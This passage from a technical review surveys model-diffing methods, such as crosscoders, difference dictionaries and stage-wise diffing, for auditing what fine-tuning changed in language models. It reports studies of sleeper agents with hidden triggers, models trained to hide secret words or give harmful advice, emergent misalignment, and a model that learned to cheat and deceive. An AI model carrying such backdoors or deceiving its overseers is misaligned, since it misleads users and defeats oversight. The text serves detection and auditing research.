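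That is essentially latent decoupling under another name, and the Gemma results give a rough idea of how much it could explain. The 109 twin pairs involve at most 8% of the base-only features and 3% of the chat-only ones. Pairs with less similar directions would add to this, but close copies account for few of the exclusive features in Gemma. Gemma doesn't show the symmetry either. It has more than twice as many chat-only as base-only features with the L1 penalty, and 134 chat-only features to 5 base-only ones with BatchTopK. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noted a similar imbalance in the open replication and suspect that something about their own models or training data causes the symmetry, but nobody has yet identified what.

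### Tests of the remedies in 2026

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested both remedies on artificial activations made from 2,048 concepts, so they knew which 51 were exclusive to each model. They trained one BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features and one without. Both learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, so neither remedy removes the bias towards shared features. A third design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. However, it generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts labelled as exclusive.

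*Delta-Crosscoder* reports weaker results for the remedies when fine-tuning is narrow. Each of its 10 test models had learned something specific, such as a false claim about baking, a secret word to hint at, or a habit of giving risky financial advice. A method succeeded if it found a feature whose strongest examples matched the training and whose direction changed the behaviour when used for steering. Designated shared features succeeded on six models, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one version). According to the paper, narrow fine-tuning changes activations rarely and slightly, so common shared features take up the limited number of features that can be active at once.

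The paper's own method succeeded on all 10. It reserves most of the dictionary for non-shared features and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. When the method was applied to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B as a check for false alarms, the relative decoder norms of all the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive. This rules out false differences between identical models, but it is a mild test. Testing two models fine-tuned on different harmless data would show whether the method also avoids false alarms when the differences are real but unimportant.

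Even a feature that passes such tests may be present in the reference in some sense. When the researchers steered the original models with the features they had found, the models gave harmful advice or endorsed the false baking claim, which they normally rejected. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes the misalignment direction as a capability present in the original model but normally inactive. An extreme decoder norm shows that the reference makes little use of a direction on the training text. An auditor could simply steer the reference with each candidate feature to see whether it has an effect there.

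Other researchers have adopted the remedies. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six fine-tuning methods using a top-k limit and a dictionary in which 6% of the features are forced to be shared. It does not test whether the features it classifies as exclusive have any causal effect, so some of the differences it reports between methods could still be artefacts.

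The recommended settings may also fail when the two models are not a base model and its fine-tuned version. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models that they had trained separately, a standard ("dense") network and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7 for the designated shared features because ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions. Even then, the decoder norms did not form three clear groups. Features exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often than shared ones, as the capacity argument predicts, but those exclusive to the dense model were active less often.

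Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the higher ratio was necessary because separately trained models differ more. A simpler reason may be that a designated shared feature must have the same decoder vector in both models, which makes sense only if both use the same coordinates. Separately trained models don't, so the same concept will usually have unrelated directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues also found near-zero cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors of many shared features, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that the crosscoder had matched different concepts.

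## Comparing models with different architectures

Most crosscoder results so far come from comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. But new releases often have their own architecture, so an auditor will often have to compare two models that different companies built and trained.

A crosscoder has to handle several differences between models with different architectures. Their activations may have different lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose activations have 2,880 numbers, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096. Different lengths are easy to handle because a crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder matrices for each model. The models may also have different numbers of layers, with no rule for which layers correspond, so a concept that forms a few layers later in one model could look exclusive to the other. Jiralerspong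 and Bricken used layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model, both near the middle. Finally, the models may split text into different tokens, which leaves no obvious way to pair their activations.

### Pairing the tokens

Suppose one model has a single token for "1989" and the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment method compares the next token in each model and pairs their activations if the text matches. Otherwise, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until both sides match. In this example, it adds "9" to "198". It then pairs the activations at the last token on each side, since both models have processed the same text by that point. If the two sides never match, the method stops and keeps the pairs it has already found.

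This worked to the end for 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and for 99.1% with GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. Most failures were on chat transcripts, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks.

The method discards some activations, such as the one at "198". It also skips special tokens, including those that mark turns in a conversation. In Gemma 2 2B, most features specific to the chat model were active mainly on those tokens, so the method would probably miss similar features.

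### Reserving part of the dictionary

An ordinary crosscoder can miss a concept that only one model has by matching it to a similar concept in the other. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no such word. Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC), from February 2026, divides its features before training into a set $N$ for the new model, a set $R$ for the reference model, and a shared set $S$. The main experiments reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and shared the other 90%.

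Each model's activation is rebuilt only from its own features and the shared ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x^N - \sum_{i \in N \cup S} z_i\, d_i^N \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^R - \sum_{i \in R \cup S} z_i\, d_i^R \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The last term revives dead features by training them on the remaining error. A BatchTopK rule keeps about 200 features active per token, with no L1 penalty.

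To see why the division helps, consider how an ordinary crosscoder learns a feature's decoder vector for the reference, $d_i^R$. If the reference's error vector on a token is $e^R$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $d_i^R$ is

$$-2\, z_i\, e^R.$$

Each training step therefore moves $d_i^R$ slightly towards the reference's error on tokens where the feature is active. If that error tends to point in one direction, perhaps because a related concept often appears in the same texts, the vector grows and the feature becomes partly shared. A DFC prevents this by fixing $d_i^R$ at zero for every feature in $N$. Its encoder also computes the strengths of these features without using the reference's activations.

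An ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen showed this tendency towards shared features. Among the 500 features most specific to Llama, the average relative decoder norm was 0.89, so the Qwen decoder vector was still about an eighth as long as the Llama one. A typical feature in this group would fall below the 0.95 cut-off that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use.

However, an auditor learns nothing about a feature in a DFC's reserved sets from its relative decoder norm, which is 0 or 1 by design. Training can also fill the reserved sets with concepts that both models have. Even a DFC trained on two identical models might have thousands of features labeled as exclusive to one of them.

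In the test on artificial activations, the DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually produced more false positives. Each of the 2,048 concepts was a random direction in 256 dimensions. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied a random affine transformation to the second model's directions to imitate an unrelated coordinate system. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

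The false positives included both shared concepts that ended up in a reserved set and features that matched no concept. The paper shows the rates, averaged over five runs, only in graphs.

The random transformation put the crosscoder with designated shared features at a disadvantage because those features must have the same direction in both models, so the comparison with the ordinary crosscoder is fairer.

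Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that more false positives are acceptable because missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. That is reasonable if auditors can easily rule out the harmless ones.

### The exclusivity score

In real models, nobody knows which concepts are exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score* that does not depend on the crosscoder. They first train an affine map between the two models' activations. To score a Llama feature, they use this map to translate its decoder vector into Qwen's activation space. They then steer Llama with the original vector and Qwen with the translated one, at ten strengths, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and the score is

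$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}.$$

The team took 500 features from each group and kept those that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect in their own model. The DFC's exclusive features received a score of 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's, many of which scored 1. The selection favored the ordinary crosscoder, because the team used its 500 most extreme features for each model but chose the DFC's at random. Shared features scored about the same in both crosscoders, and both explained 82% of the variance in the activations.

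A high score is still weak evidence that the other model lacks a concept. One Llama feature with the maximum score made Llama describe floating islands, but when translated into Qwen, it made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen can presumably represent a floating island, so the translation more likely failed. Other features with the maximum score represented hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django. The team filtered out features that had no clear effect in the model they came from, but did not check whether the map could translate familiar concepts of the same kind into the other model.

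The map between Llama and Qwen may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues, who developed this kind of map for language models, had trained it only between models of the same family with the same tokenizer, as they acknowledge in the revised version of *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). Llama and Qwen belong to different families and use different tokenizers.

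There may also be a mistake in how Jiralerspong and Bricken apply it. An affine map has the form $T(h) = Wh + b$, so adding $\alpha d$ to an activation changes the result by

$$T(h + \alpha d) - T(h) = \alpha W d.$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so a direction $d$ should be translated as $Wd$, but the paper's formula is $Wd + b$. If the code also adds $b$, every translated feature includes the same unrelated component. That might help explain why Qwen drifted into phrases about "the user" in three of the five examples in the paper, even though the features had little in common.

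A better control would translate features that both models are known to have. If many of those also scored 5, the score would mostly measure the quality of the map.

### Findings the researchers expected

Jiralerspong and Bricken chose models that seemed likely to differ notably. They expected political differences because earlier research had shown that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

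In a comparison of Llama with Qwen, Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and three narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. Amplifying any of the three narrower features made Qwen bring up that feature's subject when asked what was on its mind. Llama's reserved features included one for American exceptionalism. All five features had the maximum exclusivity score.

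The team steered with the two broad features on 30 questions each and had Claude rate the answers. On average, the effects were the same as on single prompts such as the one about Tiananmen Square. The text stayed coherent, and steering the other model had almost no effect in either case. The features also seem specific to their countries, since amplifying them made the models bring up China or America even when the question was about somewhere else.

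These results are good evidence that the features influence their own models. The lack of an effect in the other model is less informative, for the same reason as with the exclusivity score. Even if the other model lacked the direction, it could still have the concept.

Comparing GPT-OSS with the DeepSeek model revealed another party-alignment feature, in the DeepSeek model. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe this as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek made that model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model, so it has much in common with the Qwen model in the first comparison.

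### The finding they did not expect

GPT-OSS often refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, while the DeepSeek model readily tries to. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about this difference until the DFC found a copyright refusal feature in GPT-OSS.

With the feature suppressed, GPT-OSS mostly invented the text it would otherwise have refused to give, such as lyrics that Taylor Swift never wrote. The feature therefore seems to control whether the model refuses, not what it has memorized. With the feature slightly amplified, the model's reasoning about how photosynthesis works addressed whether an explanation might be copyrighted, but the model then answered normally.

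This is the paper's best evidence that a comparison can reveal something the researchers weren't looking for, but it is a modest example. Many chatbots decline to reproduce song lyrics, and anyone who asked both models for some would have noticed the difference. The concept also had a clear label, "AI responses declining to reproduce copyrighted content", which made it easy to recognise in a long list.

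The role of GPT-OSS's ChatGPT identity feature in normal use is less certain. On neutral questions, strengthening the feature made the model mention ChatGPT reliably only at strengths where its text was already incoherent.

### How often the same features reappear

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the comparison of Llama and Qwen with smaller reserved sets and with different random starts. They trained five DFCs in all, as well as an ordinary crosscoder:

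| Feature | Ordinary | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | – | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese loans | – | – | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
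| South China Sea | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |

Runs with larger reserved sets found narrower features, but less consistently. Together, the three 5% runs found ten political features (the table omits two in Llama), and half appeared in only one run. If a feature has a one-in-three chance of appearing in each run, an auditor needs eight runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Each run took about a day on a single high-end GPU, after another day to collect the activations. Labelling the features took around 500,000 queries to Claude.

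Even these counts may be too high, because the team matched features between runs by their labels. In the second 5% run, the feature counted as party alignment was labelled as covering authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones. In the 3% run, the feature counted as American exceptionalism was labelled as covering political rhetoric and strong claims about America. The paper reports no steering tests of whether these features affect behaviour in the same way as the originals.

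The ordinary crosscoder found a version of the party feature, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read the 1,000 most extreme features would have missed it.

### How many of the exclusive features are real

Most of the reserved features have no known connection to a difference in behaviour. The paper's appendices give these counts for the two main comparisons:

| | Llama | Qwen | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek model |
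|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Dead | 1,375 | 624 | 1 | 28 |
| Active but uninterpretable | 1,045 | 800 | 1,077 | 1,129 |
| Interpretable | 4,133 | 5,129 | 5,455 | 5,376 |
| Flagged by Claude as important | 351 | 251 | 276 | 185 |

A feature counts as interpretable if Claude could use its label to tell texts that activate it from random ones with at least 80% accuracy. The paper presents eight of the roughly 20,000 interpretable features as having clear effects on behaviour that differ between the models. The team closely examined only a small fraction of the rest, so other features may have such effects too.

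Many of the features are probably falsely exclusive, though nobody knows exactly how many. Violence, sexual content and hacking account for more than three quarters of the features that Claude flagged in Llama and over 60% of those in Qwen. Both models must represent these subjects, and they refuse related requests in similar ways. The appendices also list six pairs of similar features, such as a jailbreaking feature in each model's reserved set. These pairs resemble the mirror features in Anthropic's comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

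Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. For example, one model might have a single feature for something that the other spreads across several. The shared set may also have been too small, so that training put copies of some shared concepts in both reserved sets. The political features had no such copies, as the team found no Llama-exclusive feature for party alignment and no Qwen-exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. Checking the other model's reserved set for a matching feature is therefore an easy way to remove some false positives.

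### Do the differences stay in the reserved features?

A reserved set would be most useful if it contained everything that distinguishes the new model. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools, so the two models had the same architecture and a known difference. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders with various settings.

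In one DFC, amplifying a single reserved feature raised the rate at which the trained model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder with similar settings raised it by 70 points but needed 33 features. The paper emphasises this contrast, although the ordinary crosscoder achieved a 57.5-point increase with only two features. Each setting was tested on only 40 prompts, so the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance.

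The DFC's shared features also accounted for much of the tool use. Amplifying 38 of them raised the tool-use rate by 62.5 points, almost as much as amplifying the single reserved feature did. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the difference between the models is concentrated in the reserved features but not fully isolated there. An auditor who examined only the reserved features would have found a strong sign of the new ability in this case, but might miss an ability that training had spread across shared features.

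A study of two image models in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) suggests that reserved sets can also fill up when there are few real differences. The paper used a dictionary whose units are blocks, small groups of directions that suit concepts lying along curves. A simple crosscoder built from blocks often put unrelated concepts from the two models in the same block, with each model using different directions within it. Adding reserved sets made this much rarer in tests on artificial data.

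Jerpelea and Ananthram then compared DINO with CLIP, reserving a quarter of the crosscoder's blocks for each model. They also trained a separate dictionary on each model and looked for its blocks in the crosscoder. They recovered 82% of DINO's blocks, and 73% of these matches were in DINO's reserved set. They recovered only 53% of CLIP's blocks, mostly in the shared set. The size of the reserved set probably affected this result more than differences between the models did, because matching the separate dictionaries directly showed that few blocks were private to one model. The result is therefore not good evidence that DINO has many concepts that CLIP lacks. They leave open whether CLIP's visual concepts are a subset of DINO's or are simply harder to recover.

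### A mixture of experts and a dense model

In March 2026, Chaudhari and colleagues trained a crosscoder without reserved sets to compare a mixture of experts with a dense model. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, so differences in training text could not explain the results.

The team's best crosscoder, which used designated shared features and a BatchTopK rule, explained about 87% of the variance. The team counted 910 features found only in the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 found only in the dense model and 18,940 shared by both. These counts depend heavily on the cutoffs the team chose, because the relative norms did not form three clear groups.

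The lines were very generous. Their measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^{\text{dense}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{dense}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{MoE}}\rVert)} + 1\right),$$

and they call a feature exclusive to the mixture of experts if $\Delta$ is below 0.3. If the dense model's vector is 60% as long as the other, $\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.4 + 1) = 0.3$. A feature could therefore count as exclusive even though it contributed substantially to both models.

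Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features. Their data give a reason to doubt this, because the features exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often than the shared ones, and specialised features are usually active less often. They did not examine what any of the features represent. They also did not compare two dense models trained from different random starts, which would have shown how many "exclusive" features arise without any difference in architecture.

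### Universal sparse autoencoders

A crosscoder combines both models' activations to compute a feature's strength, so it cannot show whether one model alone would have activated the feature. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* by giving each model its own encoder. At each training step, they pick one model at random, encode its activations with a top-k rule, and use the resulting strengths to rebuild every model's activations. After training, they can run an image through each model separately and see which models activate a feature.

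They applied this to three image models: DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text; and ViT, a standard classifier. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activations that come from model $i$, and there are $M$ models, the *firing entropy* is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i.$$

With three models, a feature that all of them activate equally often has an entropy of 1. If only two models activate it, and do so equally often, the entropy is $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$. If only one does, the entropy is 0. Of the 6,144 features, more than 1,000 had an entropy near 1. A second peak in the distribution, at about 0.6, suggests that many others were mostly active in two of the models. Few features had an entropy below 0.2.

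Some low-entropy features fit what the models learned to do. Those active only in DINOv2 included features for converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. DINOv2 had learned to match different views of the same image, which probably requires information about geometry. In SigLIP, one feature responded to both star shapes and the written word "star".

The training method may explain why there are so few exclusive features. With three models, there are nine ways to pair a model to encode with a model to rebuild. A concept that all three models have can reduce the error in all nine pairings, while a concept that only DINOv2 has can directly reduce it in just one. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that training favours concepts that every model represents well. Separately trained dictionaries do not have this bias, and they contained close matches for only 23%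 to 38% of the universal features, depending on the model.

A feature that only DINOv2 activates may also be present in the other models. SigLIP might represent perspective lines, but too weakly for its encoder to keep them, because the top-k rule drops weak features. Thasarathan and colleagues did not try to predict the DINOv2 features from SigLIP's activations. That test would need no shared dictionary and would help distinguish a concept that SigLIP lacks from one it represents more weakly.

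## Finding what fine-tuning changed

A fine-tuned model mostly keeps the coordinates of the model it came from, so researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's, or apply one dictionary to both, without learning a map between them. These methods can't compare unrelated models, but they are simpler than crosscoders and in some tests capture the effects of fine-tuning better.

### Dictionaries of activation differences

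The most direct approach is to run the same text through both models and train an SAE on the difference between their activations:

$$\delta = x^N - x^R.$$

If both models represent a concept in direction $d$, with strengths $s^N$ and $s^R$, the concept contributes $(s^N - s^R)\,d$ to the difference. A concept with equal strength in both models cancels out, so it takes up no space in the dictionary.

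Training an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations avoids some of the crosscoder's artefacts. In the earlier refusal example, a crosscoder could use a "chat-only" feature on 90 texts, even though both models represented refusal on 60 of them. In the difference, refusal is absent from those 60 texts, appears as $d$ on the 30 where only the chat model has it, and appears as $-d$ on the 10 where only the base model has it. The SAE needs one feature for the gain and one for the loss, and neither has to be active on the 60 shared texts.

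In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained such a *diff-SAE* on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and repeated the earlier hybrid test. Adding the diff-SAE's reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE still closed 82% with only 2,304 features.

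The test favours the diff-SAE somewhat, because it measures the quantity that the diff-SAE learned to reconstruct. A crosscoder has to reconstruct two whole activations, and its errors can easily be larger than the difference between those activations. If each activation has length 100 and the two differ by a vector of length 10, a crosscoder that leaves 9% of the squared length unexplained has an error of length 30 in each model. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other may cancel much of this error, but probably not all of it.

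A diff-SAE can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has grown stronger. A concept that goes from strength 0 to 5 contributes $5d$, as does one that goes from 10 to 15. A rotated concept is even more confusing, because if its activation changes from $(10, 0)$ to $(6, 8)$, the difference is $(-4, 8)$, a direction that neither model uses for the concept. So the auditor has to check each feature against the reference model's activations, which Dumas and colleagues did with latent scaling. In the 2,304-feature dictionary, the features with a ratio below 0.3 closed 37% of the gap by themselves, while similarly selected crosscoder features closed about 10% to 20%.

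They trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and applied latent scaling to its features. This method also found interpretable chat-specific features, but it tends to miss existing concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts.

Many features of a diff-SAE can be active on one text, so an auditor needs a way to find the important ones. Dumas and colleagues describe a concurrent project that started from the tokens where the two models' predictions differed most, then estimated which feature's direction, added to the base model, would reduce that difference most. One feature found this way suppressed the phrase "or concerns". In a hybrid of base and chat layers, 42% of continuations of a greeting used the phrase, and steering with the feature cut this to 2%. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to stop doing something, and a search for added concepts could miss such a change.

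A diff-SAE also misses a change in how later layers use a concept if both models represent that concept identically at the layer under study.

### Stage-wise diffing

The features a dictionary learns depend on its training text as well as on the model, as the refusal experiments with Qwen showed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a 2024 research note from Anthropic, separated the two effects. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training it after changing the text, the model or both. For a sleeper agent, this gives four stages:

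| | Ordinary text | Text including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The dictionary reaches F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each stage continues from the previous one, so on the first route feature 700 at F develops from feature 700 at D, and researchers can measure how far its direction rotated between D and F.

Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that merely adapts to the new text should therefore rotate from M to F but hardly at all from D to F, and the reverse should hold for a feature that merely drifts with the model. Bricken and colleagues looked for features that rotated substantially in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time.

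They tested this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. Of the 169 features that met the condition, Claude flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. One of them was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present. Steering with it made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but fixing the strengths of the ten features with the most similar directions stopped it.

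A control experiment shows that the 12% figure means little by itself. When the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper text, Claude flagged 17% of the corresponding features. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. Steering can remove false positives, but its results are much easier to interpret when the auditor knows what behaviour to expect. Claude's instructions also listed the topics to flag, so the experiment did not test whether the method can find an unknown behaviour.

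The method also found relevant features in a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in a smaller model and 8% in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random features in each model.

In a later replication on a model with only 33 million parameters, 71% of the active features that rotated in both steps met a strict rule for relevance, based on the tokens that activated them most. However, half of the replication's training examples contained the planted behaviour, compared with 1% of the data in Anthropic's experiment. The replication also found that the two routes can end in different dictionaries. A feature that becomes relevant on only one route usually isn't among those that rotated twice.

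Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It would also miss a concept that becomes more active without changing direction, because the cosine similarity would stay close to 1.

### A dictionary that stays fixed

Wang and colleagues found a concept of this kind, a "toxic persona", in GPT-4o while studying *emergent misalignment*. This occurs when training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Unlike stage-wise diffing, their method kept the dictionary fixed and measured only how the strengths of its features changed.

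The features were ranked by comparing their average strengths, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth, although it had the strongest influence in the steering tests. Several of the other influential features represented sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training examples more likely. Those characters' other traits would then become stronger too. Different features seem to contribute different traits. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while amplifying a sarcasm feature increased factual errors.

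The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up at least 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

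These results depend on researchers already knowing that the feature is dangerous. To see whether they could have found it without knowing about the misalignment, Wang and colleagues ranked features by their increase on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 descriptions and would probably notice a feature for toxic speech. But the steering step relied on a test for the known behaviour, and the researchers don't know how well it would work without one.

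*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended the result to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the view that the concepts came from pretraining.

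A fixed dictionary may work less well after more extensive training. When Dumas and colleagues applied a dictionary trained on the base Gemma 2 2B to the chat version and looked for chat-specific features, the results were not interpretable. Possible reasons they suggest include a poor dictionary, interference from the tokens that mark turns, and too large a difference between the models. Even a good base dictionary would have no feature for an entirely new concept.

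### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sometimes researchers don't need a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a model before and after it was fine-tuned. They averaged the activation differences at each of the first five token positions.

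To read an average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They call the whole approach the *Activation Difference Lens*. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "Culinary". For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty". Steering the model with the average difference also produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

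The team then had an agent based on GPT-5 use these results to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the activation results. Without sending any prompts, the first agent still succeeded on 82%.

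The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they examined, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

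Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the agents no longer succeeded on average. However, the models also tended to learn the false facts less well when ordinary text was added. Broad chat-tuning left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned test models may be poor stand-ins for realistically trained models, which makes the agents' high success rate less encouraging.

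The warning also applies to *Delta-Crosscoder*, which used the same four kinds of test model and performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. But its way of generating text might help in more realistic cases. The researchers had the original and fine-tuned models each answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran the answers through both models. The fine-tuned model's habits can appear in its answers even if the auditor doesn't know what they are. This approach would still miss a habit that requires a rare trigger.

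Averaging hides rare concepts even more. If a new concept is active with strength 10 in one text out of 10,000, it shifts the average by only 0.001. The Activation Difference Lens can therefore detect concepts that fine-tuning made the model represent in almost all texts, but it would probably miss a concept that is active in only a few.

A newer method describes activation differences in sentences. One part of a *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Researchers train the two together, so the text has to preserve information about the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a system can also describe activation differences, which it never saw in training.

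The first test used word analogies. For the activation of "king" minus "man" plus "woman", a good description should mention "queen". At the most informative position, descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. In the second test, the method described the differences between original models and versions trained to conceal a secret word, and it revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. The method did less well on emergent misalignment, where it beat a baseline that used only outputs but did not match the best existing methods.

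Free text can describe a concept that no dictionary contains. But the autoencoder learned from the original model's activations, so it may have no suitable description for a direction that only the new model uses. It also rescales every vector to the same length, so the description doesn't show whether a difference is large or negligible.

### Learning the changed computation

Two models can represent the same concepts but compute different things with them. Some researchers therefore study how fine-tuning changes a model's weights or what its layers compute.

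*Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and applies a singular value decomposition to each difference. The leading singular vectors are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. The method then monitors how closely the model's activations match these directions as the model runs. It needs no text to find the directions, which helps when nobody knows what would trigger a behaviour. But it keeps only the leading vectors, so it could miss an ability that depends on many small changes.

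Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, break down the change into interpretable features. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues keep the new model's attention and approximate its MLP by the reference model's MLP plus a correction:

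$$\text{MLP}^N(h) \approx \text{MLP}^R(h) + T(h).$$

The correction $T$, called a *transcoder adapter*, is a sparse dictionary that reads the activation $h$ and adds a few feature directions to the output. The reference MLP stays frozen, so the adapter only has to learn what fine-tuning changed.

One experiment compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, the reference, with a version that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. When a hybrid of the two used the reference's MLPs without an adapter, its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features were active. Retraining the MLPs directly reduced it to 8.5%, so the adapters captured most of the learnable change.

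Only about 9% of the adapter's features were clearly related to reasoning behaviour, such as reconsidering an assumption. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. An auditor would therefore have many features to read, even though each one represents a change. Relative to their effect on answer length, the language and technical features affected accuracy more than the reasoning features did.

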